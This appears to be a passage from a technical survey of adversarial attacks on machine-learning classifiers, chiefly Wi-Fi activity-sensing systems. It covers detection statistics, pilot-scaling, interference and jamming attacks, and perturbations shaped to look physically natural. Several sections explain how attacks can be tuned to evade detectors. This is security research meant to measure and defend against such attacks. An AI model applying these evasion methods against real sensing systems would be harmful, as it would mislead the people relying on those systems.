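The best evidence on detecting attacks against trained classifiers comes from images. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to a classifier that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes. The second network took its input from one of the classifier's inner layers and learned to tell clean images from attacked ones. Half the test images were clean and half were attacked, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

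The more damaging attacks were easier for a machine to detect, although people couldn't perceive any of the changes. The classifier was right on 91.3% of clean images. The detector was more than 80% accurate on every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate on those that pushed it below 10%.

A detector with 90% accuracy would still perform poorly in a home. If it were wrong equally often on clean and attacked data, it would wrongly flag one clean window in ten, which is 36 false alarms an hour with ten-second windows.

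A detector trained on small perturbations also worked reasonably well on larger ones from the same attack, while one trained on large perturbations often missed small ones. This is consistent with larger perturbations leaving the same traces as small ones, but stronger.

In a test on larger photographs, detection accuracy was at least 85% except for one setting of one attack, where it was no better than chance. But when Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on the same attack with three times the budget, it detected the smaller-budget version with 78% accuracy. The attack had left traces that the original detector failed to learn, so a detector's failure is only weak evidence that an attack is undetectable.

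These attackers didn't know about the detector. Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about it and added its response to the objective, much as Frederickson and colleagues added $\Lambda$. Detection then fell close to chance at some settings, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. When the researchers trained the detector against such attacks, the detector's accuracy stayed above 70%.

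*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) detects attacks by adding random noise to an image and measuring how the logits change. The logits of a clean image tend not to drift in any particular direction, while those of an attacked image tend to drift back towards the true class, because the perturbation depends on details that noise disturbs. The researchers varied the attack's strength by changing its budget and, separately, by randomly deleting part of the perturbation. In both cases, stronger attacks caused more errors and were easier to detect.

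Varying one attack's strength is more informative than comparing different attacks. If one method does more damage and is also easier to detect than another, some other difference between them could explain both results.

### Does an attack have to be small if nobody is looking?

Hardly anyone looks at raw CSI in an ordinary home, so an attacker there might be able to make the perturbation as large as the equipment allows. In *Wild Patterns*, a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that attackers should aim for the smallest change. They trace this idea to early studies that used tiny changes to examine how unstable neural networks are, which is a different question from security. They expect a real attacker to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label, within whatever limits apply. They recommend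 plotting accuracy against increasing perturbation size, so that a designer can see how far accuracy might fall at each size.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, object that a curve like this leaves out detection. A larger perturbation is more likely to cause a misclassification but also more likely to set off a detector. The attacker needs to cause an error without being detected, and the chance of doing so can peak at a moderate perturbation size and then fall. Perturbations must therefore be small wherever a good detector is running, even if no human ever sees the data.

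They demonstrate the peak with the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same kind of tiny photographs as Metzen and colleagues used. The detector looks for unusual activity in the classifier's inner layers. At the best attack size for the attacker, about 13% of attacks caused an error and escaped detection. In related work, an attacker who knew both the classifier and the detector reached about 25%. Nearly all the attacks in that test fooled the classifier, so the detector caught around three quarters of them.

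This shows that a peak can exist, so a bigger attack doesn't always succeed more often, but it doesn't show how common such peaks are. Both figures come from one attack on one image dataset, and Miller and Kesidis had helped to design the detector.

Part of the dispute is about what detectors do. Miller and colleagues suspect that Biggio and Roli have in mind a detector that flags only uncertain answers, which an attacker could easily avoid by making the classifier very confident. But Biggio and Roli's review also describes a more sophisticated defence, built for a humanoid robot's vision system, that rejected any image whose neural-network features were too far from those of the training images.

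That defence worked only against small perturbations. Larger ones were harder for the detector to spot because they made the image's features indistinguishable from those of the attacker's target class, even though the image still looked nothing like that kind of object. People could just barely see these larger changes.

Miller and colleagues are right about detectors whose score rises with the size of the change, but the robot example shows that not all detectors work that way. If a home sensor has no detector, Biggio and Roli's argument is stronger. A large perturbation then has little downside for the attacker until it breaks something people notice, such as the internet connection.

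### The simplest case: a known change in random noise

Suppose a defender knows what a clean window should look like apart from random noise, and also knows the perturbation δ an attacker would use. She subtracts the expected clean window from the observed one, leaving a remainder $r$. Without an attack, the numbers in $r$ are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An attack adds δ to that noise.

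The most powerful test for telling the two cases apart measures how far $r$ extends in the direction of δ:

$$T = \frac{r\cdot\delta}{\|\delta\|}.$$

The standard deviation of $T$ is σ in both cases. Its mean is zero for clean windows and $\|\delta\|$ for attacked ones. Let $Q(z)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $z$. To get a false-alarm rate of α, the defender raises the alarm whenever $T$ exceeds $\sigma Q^{-1}(\alpha)$. An attacked window then sets it off with probability

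$$P(\text{detect}) = Q\!\left(Q^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the attacker uses the same perturbation in $n$ independent windows, the defender can add up the values of $T$. The sum has mean $n\|\delta\|$ but a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, so $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ in the formula becomes $\sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|/\sigma$, which is twice as large with four windows as with one.

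In the three-activity example, the shortest change that caused any error had length 0.537, and the shortest that produced "sit" had length 1.0. With σ = 0.5 and α = 5%, the defender catches them this often:

| Attacker's goal | Length of δ | Caught in one window | Caught over four windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.537 | 28% | 69% |
| "Sit" | 1.0 | 64% | 99% |

For "sit" in one window, $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ is 2 and $Q^{-1}(0.05)$ is 1.645. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 1.645 − 2 = −0.355 about 64% of the time. An attacker who needs this label for four windows in a row has only about a 1% chance of escaping detection, while one who accepts any error has a 31% chance. In this example, requiring a specific label therefore makes an attack easier to detect, even if both attackers are able to make the larger perturbation.

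The table overstates the defender's chances in several ways. With ten-second windows, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 18 false alarms an hour. To have fewer than one false alarm a day, she would need a rate of about one in 10,000. She would then detect the "sit" perturbation only 4% of the time in one window, or 61% of the time over four windows.

She also needs to know the clean signal, but no one knows exactly how a person would have moved in the next ten seconds. If she has to estimate it, the estimation error adds to σ. Real errors are also rarely independent across readings or windows. For example, if the wearer has an unusual gait, it will affect all four windows, so they provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

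Noise that can hide an attack can also cause errors without one. With σ = 0.5, noise alone would carry the clean window across the boundary between "walk" and "fall" about 14% of the time, a poor error rate for a recogniser. Suppose a better system has a flat boundary that noise crosses only 1% of the time. The boundary must then be 2.33σ from the clean window. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the defender would have a 75% chance of detecting, from one window, a perturbation just long enough to reach that boundary. In this idealised setting, noise does little to hide an attack on an accurate recogniser.

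### Why repeating a perturbation helps the defender

A defender usually doesn't know δ in advance. She can still check whether the remainder has more energy than noise would produce, but this test is much weaker. In the wearable window of 10,500 numbers, noise contributes an average energy of 10,500σ², with a standard deviation of about 145σ² between windows. A perturbation with $\|\delta\|/\sigma = 2$ adds only 4σ², so the test can barely detect it from a single window.

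If the attacker repeats one universal perturbation, the defender can average the remainders from many windows, which reduces the noise but preserves the perturbation. After about 106 windows, or 18 minutes, she would detect the attack roughly nine times in ten at a false-alarm rate of 5%. She can then use the average as an estimate of δ in the more powerful test.

The defender loses this advantage if the attacker computes a new, unrelated perturbation for each window, because averaging then cancels the perturbations along with the noise. She can only add up the excess energy across windows, and would need more than 11,000 of them, or about 31 hours, to do as well.

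This matters most for over-the-air attacks, which often depend on a universal perturbation and so give the defender a pattern to find. The pattern is harder to find if the perturbation starts at a different point in each window or if the room alters it, because the copies no longer line up. An attacker could also alternate between several perturbations. Metzen and colleagues cite earlier work on images that found many universal perturbations with little in common.

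### When a stronger attack is no easier to notice

"Strength" can mean the size of the perturbation or the harm it does. The Gaussian formula links detection to size. It links detection to harm only if the attacker has to make a bigger change to do more harm, and a better-aimed perturbation can do more harm without being bigger.

In the earlier wearable example, a well-aimed perturbation moved the score gap about a hundred times as far as a random one of the same size. Only the well-aimed one would change the label, but both have the same PSR, and a test of total energy would give the same result for both. An attacker who improves the aim can therefore do more harm without becoming easier to detect with that test, or do the same harm with a smaller change.

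Metzen and colleagues found that attack methods differed in how easy they were to detect relative to the damage they did. FGSM, a single-step method, was generally easy to detect. DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates where the nearest class boundary is and steps towards it, was much harder to detect, and the basic iterative method was in between.

A precisely aimed attack can leave detectable traces, as the noise test of Roth and colleagues shows, but an attacker who knows about a test can also aim to avoid it. In Roth and colleagues' experiments on the tiny photographs, such an attacker lowered the detection rate from 94–99% to 71–81%, depending on the model. A different attack, described in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), then got past the test without changing any pixel by more than about 3% of its range.

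A perturbation can also be large in a way that the detector doesn't measure. Suppose a detector checks only the average and spread of each accelerometer channel. Playing a window backwards can change individual readings a lot but leaves the average and spread unchanged, and sitting down played backwards looks a lot like standing up. In the Gaussian formula, only the part of δ that affects the detector's measurements counts. If that part is zero, the detector flags attacked windows just as often as clean ones.

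A detector that also checked the order of the readings might close that gap by detecting that the reversed movement doesn't fit with the windows before and after it. But each added check can cause more false alarms, so the defender has to raise the thresholds to keep the total down, which makes every check less sensitive.

Even a detector that measures everything can fail if the attacker sees the data before choosing the perturbation. If a single clean reading follows a Gaussian distribution around zero, an attacker who flips its sign changes it by about 1.6σ on average. The altered reading still has exactly the same distribution as a clean one, so no test on that reading alone can do better than guessing. The formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that δ is fixed before the noise is added. Smirnov (2024) studies the general problem in *Detecting adversarial attacks on random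 samples* and derives thresholds, in terms of the size of the change and the number of values altered, at which detection becomes impossible. A customer who doctors her own tracker data can look at the readings first, but someone interfering with a radio signal from across the room usually can't.

Finally, a change can resemble the way clean data vary anyway. People walk faster or slower, a watch strap turns on the wrist, and somebody moves the sofa between the router and the receiver. The noise in the simple case has the same σ in every direction, but real variation doesn't. If Σ is the covariance matrix of clean windows, which records how much the readings vary and how they vary together, then $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ becomes

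$$\sqrt{\delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

Suppose clean windows have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A perturbation of length 1 is then 0.5 standard deviations in the variable direction and 10 in the stable one. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the defender would catch it 13% of the time in the variable direction and almost always in the stable one. A detector calibrated to a single wearer has less natural variation to allow for than one that must accept everybody, so it can detect smaller perturbations.

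An attack that resembles natural variation may not cause a misclassification, though. If many people wear the strap slightly turned, the training data probably include examples of this, and the recogniser has learned to ignore it. Metzen and colleagues use a theory by Tanay and Griffin to explain why tiny perturbations are so detectable. According to the theory, such perturbations work where a class boundary runs very close to the data and almost parallel to them, which is most likely in directions where clean data hardly vary. If activity recognisers behave the same way, the smallest perturbations that fool them are also among the easiest for a well-calibrated detector to find, and an attacker who wants to look natural will need a larger perturbation.

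## Wi-Fi sensing: attacks through the radio signal

An attacker who can't access a Wi-Fi sensor's data can still change the radio signal that the data come from. Researchers have altered a known part of each packet at the transmitter, added interference from a second device, and silenced the transmitter for a few hundredths of a second at a time. These methods all change the channel state information (CSI) that the classifier receives, but they differ in how precisely the attacker can control the change and how much they disrupt ordinary network traffic.

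### How a receiver estimates the channel

Near the start of every packet, the transmitter sends a pilot sequence that the Wi-Fi standard fixes in advance. Let $x$ be the pilot value on one frequency, $h$ the room's effect on that frequency and $n$ the noise. The receiver picks up

$$y = hx + n.$$

It knows $x$ and needs $h$. Commercial systems widely use least squares, according to Li and colleagues. This method picks the estimate $\hat h$ that makes $|y - \hat h x|^2$ as small as possible. With one pilot value per frequency, the answer is

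$$\hat h = \frac{y}{x} = h + \frac{n}{x}.$$

The receiver takes $x$ from the standard, whatever the transmitter actually sent. If the transmitter scales the pilot by a factor α, the receiver picks up $\alpha hx + n$ and still divides by $x$:

$$\hat h' = \alpha h + \frac{n}{x}.$$

Ignoring noise, the estimate is α times the correct value. If the room weakens a frequency to 0.8 of its original strength and α is 1.5, the receiver estimates 1.2 instead of 0.8. The receiver can't distinguish a change in the transmitter from a change in the room using the pilot alone.

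Li and colleagues checked this on one frequency, where the unaltered amplitude was 1.19. With α = 3 the formula predicts 3.58, and they measured 3.59. With α = 0.5 it predicts 0.60, and they measured 0.65. The second error is larger, about 9%, perhaps because α shrinks the signal but not the noise.

The receiver also uses $\hat h$ to undo the room's effect on the rest of the packet. A data symbol $s$ arrives as $hs$, and the receiver divides it by $\hat h = \alpha h$, which leaves $s/\alpha$. In the simplest Wi-Fi modulations, only the symbol's phase carries information, so a positive $\alpha$ leaves the message intact. Faster modulations also encode data in the amplitude, so the same scaling can cause errors. In simulations by Li and colleagues, errors became more common as $\alpha$ fell, so they kept every $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 3.

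### A fixed set of factors for every activity

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the transmitter, for example a hijacked router, and has a copy of the classifier. She wants the sensor to output a label of her choice whatever the person is doing, so she computes one universal perturbation per target label from CSI recorded during all the activities.

The optimiser first finds an additive perturbation δ with the margin loss described earlier. It then converts δ into multiplicative factors by dividing the altered CSI by the original, because scaling the pilots can only multiply the CSI. During training it also adds recordings of the empty room from different times of day, so that the attack still works despite interference and hardware noise.

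Thirty-five volunteers performed six activities: kicking, pushing, raising their arms, sitting, squatting and walking. Fifteen were in an apartment, fifteen in an office and five on a balcony. The researchers then broadcast the altered packets while volunteers repeated the activities, and collected 1,600 attacked windows. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 90.47% of the time on average, with rates of 91.75% in the apartment, 88.01% in the office and 91.67% on the balcony.

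The lowest rate for any pair of activities was 65%, in the office. The rates for single pairs are rough, because the 1,600 windows were spread over three rooms and every combination of true and chosen label, leaving fewer than 20 for each pair in each room. The average is much more reliable. It also means that the attack comes close to denial of sensing, since the classifier almost always outputs the chosen label.

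The size of the perturbation is less clear. Li and colleagues designed the attack to keep the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) at or below 0.05, or −26 dB, but they don't report the PSR of the signals that actually arrived. The cap is also hard to reconcile with the range they allowed for α. If all 52 frequencies are equally strong, halving just one of them for a whole window gives a PSR of $0.5/\sqrt{52}$, or about 0.07, which exceeds the cap. An attack within the cap could use factors near 0.5 or 3 only on weak frequencies or for a few packets.

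The measure of stealth was packet loss, which rose from 14.24% without the attack to 16.23% with it. At 50 packets a second, that is about one more lost packet every second. Few users would notice the difference, but this is not a demanding test of stealth because the link already lost one packet in seven without the attack.

They propose, but did not test, a detector that would look for disturbances in the phase of the CSI (the angle of each complex number). In their formula, however, multiplying by a positive α changes a number's size but does not change its angle, so the detector would have to rely on side effects in real hardware.

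Comparing two estimates of the channel looks like a more promising check. The receiver makes the first from the pilots and, after decoding the packet, can make the second from the data. The attack alters only the pilots, so the two estimates would differ by the factor α. This check requires access to the raw signal, which sensing software usually lacks. Software with access only to CSI could still divide each frequency's amplitudes by their average over the window, but this cancels a factor only if it stays the same from packet to packet.

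### How much the attacker's model matters

In a smaller test with five people in the apartment, Li and colleagues compared two ways of computing the perturbation. The Carlini–Wagner method produced the chosen label 93.45% of the time, and the single-step fast gradient method 64.08%. However, the fast gradient method reached 99.5% for "squat", so an attacker who needs only one label may not need the Carlini–Wagner method.

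The attack also worked on a transformer, a different type of neural network, with 86.81% success when the attacker had a copy of it. Success fell sharply when she had to compute the perturbation on a substitute model:

| Difference between the substitute and the real model | Windows given the chosen label |
|---|---|
| Same design, trained on different people | 65.98% |
| Convolutional network with two layers instead of three | 49.05% |
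| LSTM instead of a convolutional network | 27.17% |
| Transformer instead of a convolutional network | 20.01% |

Li and colleagues compare these rates with random guessing, which they put at 18%. By that standard the attack on the transformer barely works, but the comparison may be misleading. The rate of 0.58% without an attack suggests that the count leaves out windows in which the person was already doing the target activity. If the transfer tests use the same count, the transformer's rate without an attack would also be near 1%. A rate of 20% would then mean that the attack changed many labels without controlling what they became, which is enough for an attacker who wants denial but not for one who wants "sit". If the count includes those windows, 20% could mean that the attack did almost nothing. The share of windows that the transformer still labelled correctly would show which explanation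 is right, but Li and colleagues don't report it.

### Interference from another protocol

An attacker who doesn't control the transmitter can add a signal of her own. *IS-WARS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues) uses ZigBee, a low-power radio protocol for smart-home devices that shares the 2.4 GHz band with Wi-Fi. A Wi-Fi receiver can't decode ZigBee, so it treats the extra energy as part of the channel. Its channel estimate changes from $h$ to roughly $h + h_Z$, where $h_Z$ is the ZigBee device's contribution.

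The attacker controls the device's position, power and frequencies, and in a more advanced version its movement. She can't set the change on each Wi-Fi frequency separately, and she doesn't need a copy of the classifier. Her goal is any error. Huang and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min\ \kappa(\hat H') \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\hat H') - V(\hat H) \ge T,$$

where $\hat H$ and $\hat H'$ are the clean and disturbed channel estimates, $V$ is whatever feature the recogniser computes from them, and $T$ is the smallest change likely to cause an error. The condition number κ is the largest singular value of the matrix divided by the smallest. When it is high, a small error in the received signal can become a large one in the decoded message.

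So the attacker requires at least a set amount of damage and, among the attacks that achieve it, tries to choose one that keeps packets readable. But the criterion fits the experiment poorly. With one antenna at each end, the channel at each frequency is a single number, and the condition number of a single number is always 1. The condition number can distinguish one attack from another only if $\hat H'$ is a larger matrix, for instance one with a row for each frequency and a column for each packet.

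Huang and colleagues tested the attack on a neural network with recordings from ten volunteers and five activity labels. Accuracy fell from about 93% to 53%. Random guessing among five labels would be right only 20% of the time, so 53% is not close to random guessing, as they describe it. The attacked system was unreliable, but an observer could still learn a good deal from it. Among the gentle activities, resting was mislabelled most often (61.25% of windows), because interference makes a still person look like someone moving their hands.

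As a stealth test, they measured network performance. The share of packets that arrived fell from 87.63% to 84.10%. For comparison, they replaced the attacker with an ordinary ZigBee device that stayed in one place:

| Interference | Packets that arrived | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.63% | 93% |
| Ordinary ZigBee device | 49.11% | 76% |
| Attacker | 84.10% | 53% |
| Both | 47.42% | 59% |

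The ordinary device did far more harm to the network than the attacker did, but less to activity recognition. Huang and colleagues explain that strong interference stops packets from arriving at all, so the ones that do get through are mostly clean. An attacker has to disturb packets without destroying them. The comparison somewhat favors the attacker, because she could tune her power, while the ordinary device's figures are averaged over a wide range of powers. Still, it shows why packet loss is a poor way to detect this kind of attack.

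Filtering didn't help. After a standard noise-removal step, the difference between attacked and clean recordings, relative to the strength of the clean signal, was almost ten times as large as before. Huang and colleagues also argue that a detector that looks for interference peaks on a few frequencies would miss an attack spread across the whole channel, but they report no measurement of this.

WiAdv applies a similar idea to gesture recognition. According to Li and colleagues, it modifies the Doppler shift in the CSI, which carries information about how fast a hand moves. They say users might notice the attack because it damages the data part of packets as well as the preamble. WiIntruder, a universal attack, switches between perturbation patterns. This should weaken the averaging defence described earlier, although a defender who could tell when each pattern was in use could still average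 within it.

### Removing packets instead of changing them

A Wi-Fi transmitter checks whether the channel is free before it sends, and waits if another device is using it. *Physical-World Attack towards WiFi-based Behavior Recognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues, describes an attack that exploits this rule. If a system sends 100 packets a second and an activity lasts two seconds, the classifier should receive 200 rows of CSI, but some rows go missing each time the attacker occupies the channel. The attacker controls which rows are missing without altering the values in the rest.

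For the untargeted attack, the attacker transmits at random moments and doesn't need to know anything about the classifier. Liu and colleagues examined more than 2,000 normal samples and found that over half already contained gaps, caused by the person's body, other networks or imperfect hardware. There were rarely more than eight gaps in a second, and most lasted less than 80 milliseconds, so the attack stays within those limits to be inconspicuous. Even within these limits, eight gaps would block the channel for about a third of every second if their lengths were spread evenly up to the maximum.

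They tested the attack with 17 volunteers on rebuilt versions of four published systems and report success of about 80%. They define untargeted success as Li and colleagues do, so subtracting it from clean accuracy gives the accuracy left under attack. The table uses the best result for each system across three rooms and two types of attacking transmitter.

| System | Labels | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success | Accuracy left | Guessing |
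|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFall | 4 | 98.5% | 74.5% | 24.0% | 25% |
| STFT | 6 | 99.7% | 83.4% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| SignFi (hand signs) | 10 | 97.6% | 87.7% | 9.9% | 10% |
| WiLSTM | 6 | 97.3% | 58.6% | 38.7% | 16.7% |

On three of the four systems, random gaps reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. SignFi looks more vulnerable than WiFall only because it has more labels, so guesses are right less often. Chance-level accuracy alone doesn't prove denial. However, *Time to Think the Security of WiFi-based Behavior Recognition Systems*, the journal version of the work by Liu, He and colleagues, includes a map of the data in which attacked samples of walking, sitting and falling are almost completely mixed together, as they should be under denial.

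For the targeted attack, the attacker also has to know when the activity starts and train a substitute classifier. Gradient methods don't work here because a packet is either present or missing, so Liu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It represents each jamming pattern as a string of zeros (packet missing) and ones (packet present) and scores it by the substitute's confidence in the chosen label. It copies the best strings, swaps the ends of some pairs and flips a few digits at random, then repeats. The score is calculated over many recordings of the activity, with several small delays because the attacker never starts at exactly the right moment.

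The attack produced the chosen label in 60% of cases on WiFall, 55% on STFT and WiLSTM, and 48.5% on SignFi, again using the result from the better transmitter. The published figure of 60% is therefore the best of the four results. When the real classifier differed from the substitute, success fell to 32.5% on SignFi and by 7 to 13 percentage points on the other three systems. Distances up to 28 metres and a concrete wall hardly affected the attack, because the attacker's signal only has to be strong enough to make the transmitter wait.

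Liu and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine to detect the attack. This type of model learns a boundary around normal data and rejects whatever falls outside it. It caught every attacked sample but also rejected about half of the normal ones, which would mean about 900 false alarms an hour with consecutive two-second windows. Since just over half of normal samples contain gaps, a detector that flagged any gap would score about the same. It is therefore unclear whether the model learned anything specific to the attack.

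Even if each gap stays within normal limits, the household's internet connection may slow down enough to reveal the attack. Liu and colleagues don't measure this slowdown.

### A router that hides its owner

The clearest attempt at denial is meant to protect privacy. In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) built GRAW, which runs on a home's router. It alters the router's pilot signals so that a device secretly using the router's packets to recognise activities can no longer do so.

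The methods above compute a perturbation for a complete window, but a router in this position must send each packet before the person has finished moving. The attacker also doesn't know how long the hidden recogniser's windows are or when they begin. Kim and colleagues point out that the attack of Li and colleagues assumes knowledge of the window's length and sampling rate, so that the perturbation lines up with the window. They add that WiAdv and several other attacks also assume knowledge of the model.

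GRAW gets around this by doing the slow work before deployment. Its designers first train a substitute recogniser on labelled recordings and use the fast gradient method to compute a good perturbation for each complete recording. They then train a second network to imitate those perturbations from only the five most recent CSI readings. They train it against a third network, which learns to distinguish the imitations from the originals. Only the second network runs during an attack, and it takes 0.6 milliseconds per update, well within the 20 milliseconds available.

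"Zero-knowledge" therefore means that GRAW needs no information about the target recogniser. It still needs labelled CSI of the activities it is meant to hide.

Receivers with several antennas cause a further difficulty, because one pilot serves them all. If the room's effect at the antennas is the vector $\mathbf h$ and the pilot changes by $b$, the CSI changes by $\mathbf h\,b/x$. The changes at different antennas always keep the same proportions as $\mathbf h$. GRAW picks the $b$ that comes closest to the change $\mathbf a$ that it wants:

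$$b = x\,\frac{\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf a}{\|\mathbf h\|^2}.$$

For example, let $\mathbf h = (1, 2)$ and $\mathbf a = (0.4, 0.3)$. Then $b/x = 0.2$, and the actual change is (0.2, 0.4). The first antenna gets half of the intended change, and the second gets too much. This mismatch had little effect in tests. Compared with a hypothetical version that has a separate pilot for each pair of antennas, GRAW needed at most 1.9 dB more to reach 50% success and only 0.1 dB more to reach chance level.

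Kim and colleagues tested seven recognisers on recordings from five environments, including one where an obstacle blocked the direct path. They define success as the fraction of the original accuracy that the attack removes. Of the methods they tested for use over the air, only GRAW reduced all seven recognisers to chance level.

As with the other attacks, average accuracy can hide the information that still leaks about particular activities. At −3 dB, one recogniser almost never identified a fall, but its accuracy for running dropped far less, so anyone watching its output could still have learned something about when the person ran. On the researchers' own recordings, most attacked windows were classified as "turn", which is closer to true denial.

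### What GRAW costs the network

Kim and colleagues report that GRAW keeps packet success above 99%. That figure and the chance-level accuracy don't come from the same setting. In a live test with two antennas at each end, each sending its own data, the results were:

| PSR | Perturbation relative to the pilot | Effect on recognition | Packets received correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 dB | 0.63 | Removes over half of the accuracy | 99.7% |
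| −3 dB | 0.71 | Removes over half of the accuracy | 96.3% |
| −2 dB | 0.79 | Chance level | Not given |

Halving a 93% accuracy leaves about 46%, which is still above the 20% expected from guessing among the five activities in this test. Achieving denial while keeping packets reliable requires the antennas to carry the same data. Kim and colleagues state that packets then stay reliable up to a PSR of 2 dB, past the point where recognition falls to chance. The household would avoid lost packets but have a lower top speed, because the two antennas would carry one stream of data instead of two.

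The errors were also concentrated in a few packets, which had nearly half their bits wrong, about as many as guessing each bit would produce. Most packets arrived without errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that strong settings noticeably degrade the link, and recommend switching GRAW on only when someone needs it.

At −2 dB, these perturbations are 0.79 of the pilot, about sixteen times Li and colleagues' cap of 0.05. Part of the gap arises because Li and colleagues' attacker had a copy of the classifier and GRAW doesn't. But Kim and colleagues also adapted the older method and used a public dataset to test it on a move from a room with a clear path to one without. There it needed more than 5 dB, which is nearly twice the size of the pilot. They had to stretch the recordings to a fixed length to run it, so the test didn't show the older attack at its best. The result still suggests that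 a fixed perturbation loses much of its power in an unfamiliar room. GRAW's imitator, which adapts to the latest readings, held up better.

The two groups also disagree about who could carry out such an attack. Li and colleagues imagine an attacker who replaces the software on an ordinary router, and mention popular open-source router systems as one way to do this. Kim and colleagues write that neither ordinary Wi-Fi chips nor those open-source systems give access to the pilots, and they want manufacturers to build GRAW into their products. Both groups ran their live tests on programmable research radios, so neither has shown the attack on a home router. A manufacturer is better placed to carry it out than a hacker, unless the hacker can alter the chip itself.

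Even a manufacturer's version would protect a tenant only from devices that use her own router's packets. It wouldn't stop a neighbour from sensing through the wall with his own transmitter and receiver, because they don't use her router's pilots. GRAW might also be noticed. Kim and colleagues didn't run a detector, and a change of this size should be easy to spot in the CSI. Detection matters less here than in the other attacks, because blocking the sensing protects the tenant's privacy even if someone notices it.

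The strength figures below use different definitions and can't be ranked directly.

| Attack | Goal | Attacker's position | Strength | Stealth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chosen label | Controls the transmitter and has a copy of the classifier | 90.47% of windows get the chosen label | Packet loss rises from 14.24% to 16.23%; no detector |
| Huang and colleagues (IS-WARS) | Any error | Separate ZigBee device nearby | Accuracy falls from 93% to 53% | Packet success falls from 87.63% to 84.10%; no detector |
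| Liu and colleagues, random gaps | Any error | Separate Wi-Fi device, no knowledge of the classifier | Accuracy falls to chance on three of four systems at best | Gaps mostly within normal limits; a detector catches all attacks but rejects half of normal samples |
| Liu and colleagues, planned gaps | Chosen label | The same device, plus a substitute classifier and knowledge of when the activity starts | 48.5–60% get the chosen label, depending on the system | Designed to keep gaps within the same limits |
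| Kim and colleagues (GRAW) | Denial of sensing | Runs on the router | Chance-level accuracy on seven recognisers | 99.7% packet success at a setting too weak for denial; more antennas' worth of repetition needed for both; no detector |

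## How physical limits reduce attack success on Wi-Fi sensing

An attacker who alters stored channel state information (CSI) can change every number separately, but real rooms and moving bodies change neighbouring numbers together. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) measured how much less often an attack on stored data succeeds when its perturbations must resemble changes a room could produce. They published the first version of their benchmark in November 2025 and have since revised it to cover five types of model, four datasets and four attack budgets. The two versions differ on how much the physical limits reduce attack success and on which models are weakest.

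The attacker in the benchmark has broken into the sensing device and alters the processed CSI just before it reaches the classifier. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes gave her this access to find the most damage an attacker could do. She could make changes that are physically impossible for a radio signal, but they assume she obeys physical limits to avoid detection.

The first version uses three public datasets. UT-HAR has seven activities, NTU-HAR has six, and NTU-HID has the gaits of fourteen people. An NTU window contains 171,000 numbers, covering three antennas, 114 frequencies and 500 packets. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained three small networks, with 29,000 to 82,000 parameters, and three large ones, with 227,000 to 11.2 million. They attacked the networks with signal-to-noise budgets of 40, 20 and 10 dB, which limited the perturbation to 1%, 10% and 32% of the signal's magnitude.

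Their formula for attack success counts every attacked window that the model mislabels. However, some of their reported rates are below 1%, while most of the models mislabel several percent of clean windows. The reported rates must therefore exclude windows that the model already got wrong without an attack.

### Making a perturbation resemble a change in the room

The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD) with extra steps after each update. The first extra step smooths the perturbation across frequency. Echoes reach the receiver at slightly different times, and the spread of their delays, $\tau$, determines how quickly the channel changes from one frequency to the next. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes build a matrix with entries such as

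$$C_{ij} = \exp\!\big(-(2\pi\tau\,|f_i-f_j|)^2\big)$$

and replace δ with $C\delta$, so that each frequency's change becomes a weighted sum of the changes around it. Take a delay spread of 50 nanoseconds and frequencies 312.5 kHz apart, the usual Wi-Fi spacing. The next frequency then has a weight of 0.99, the tenth 0.38 and the twentieth 0.02. If δ raises one frequency and lowers the next, the two changes mostly cancel, but a broad bump across many frequencies survives.

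The second step does the same across time by taking a weighted average over neighbouring packets. Kim and colleagues put the Doppler shifts from human movement at 30 Hz or less, so a perturbation that varies much faster than that can't be mistaken for a person moving.

The third step adjusts the perturbation to reflect the correlation between antennas. Nearby antennas receive similar signals, and a covariance matrix estimated from clean CSI measures how similar they are. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes factor this matrix as $LL^{\mathsf H}$ and multiply the perturbation by $L^{\mathsf T}$. For two antennas with a correlation of 0.8, this turns a change of $(a, b)$ into $(a,\ 0.8a + 0.6b)$, so opposite changes of (1, −1) become (1, 0.2).

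They also add a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity between clean and attacked windows with the similarity within each group, and is close to zero when the two groups look alike. The penalty serves the same purpose as $\Lambda$ in the objective of Frederickson and colleagues, which traded damage against detectability. Finally, the attacker rescales δ so that its length is exactly ε.

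A detector that uses the covariance of clean data should find a smooth perturbation harder to flag than a rough one of the same size. Suppose the values at two neighbouring frequencies each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Raising both by 0.1 moves the pair only 0.1 standard deviations, because clean data vary a lot in that direction. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 moves the pair 1.4 standard deviations, because clean data vary little in that direction.

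Gopalakrishnan and Hailes ran no detector in the first version and did not measure detection in the revision either. The penalty makes attacked windows more like clean ones by a single measure, and a detector could use a different one. Their claim about stealth is a reasonable but untested prediction.

### Success at each budget

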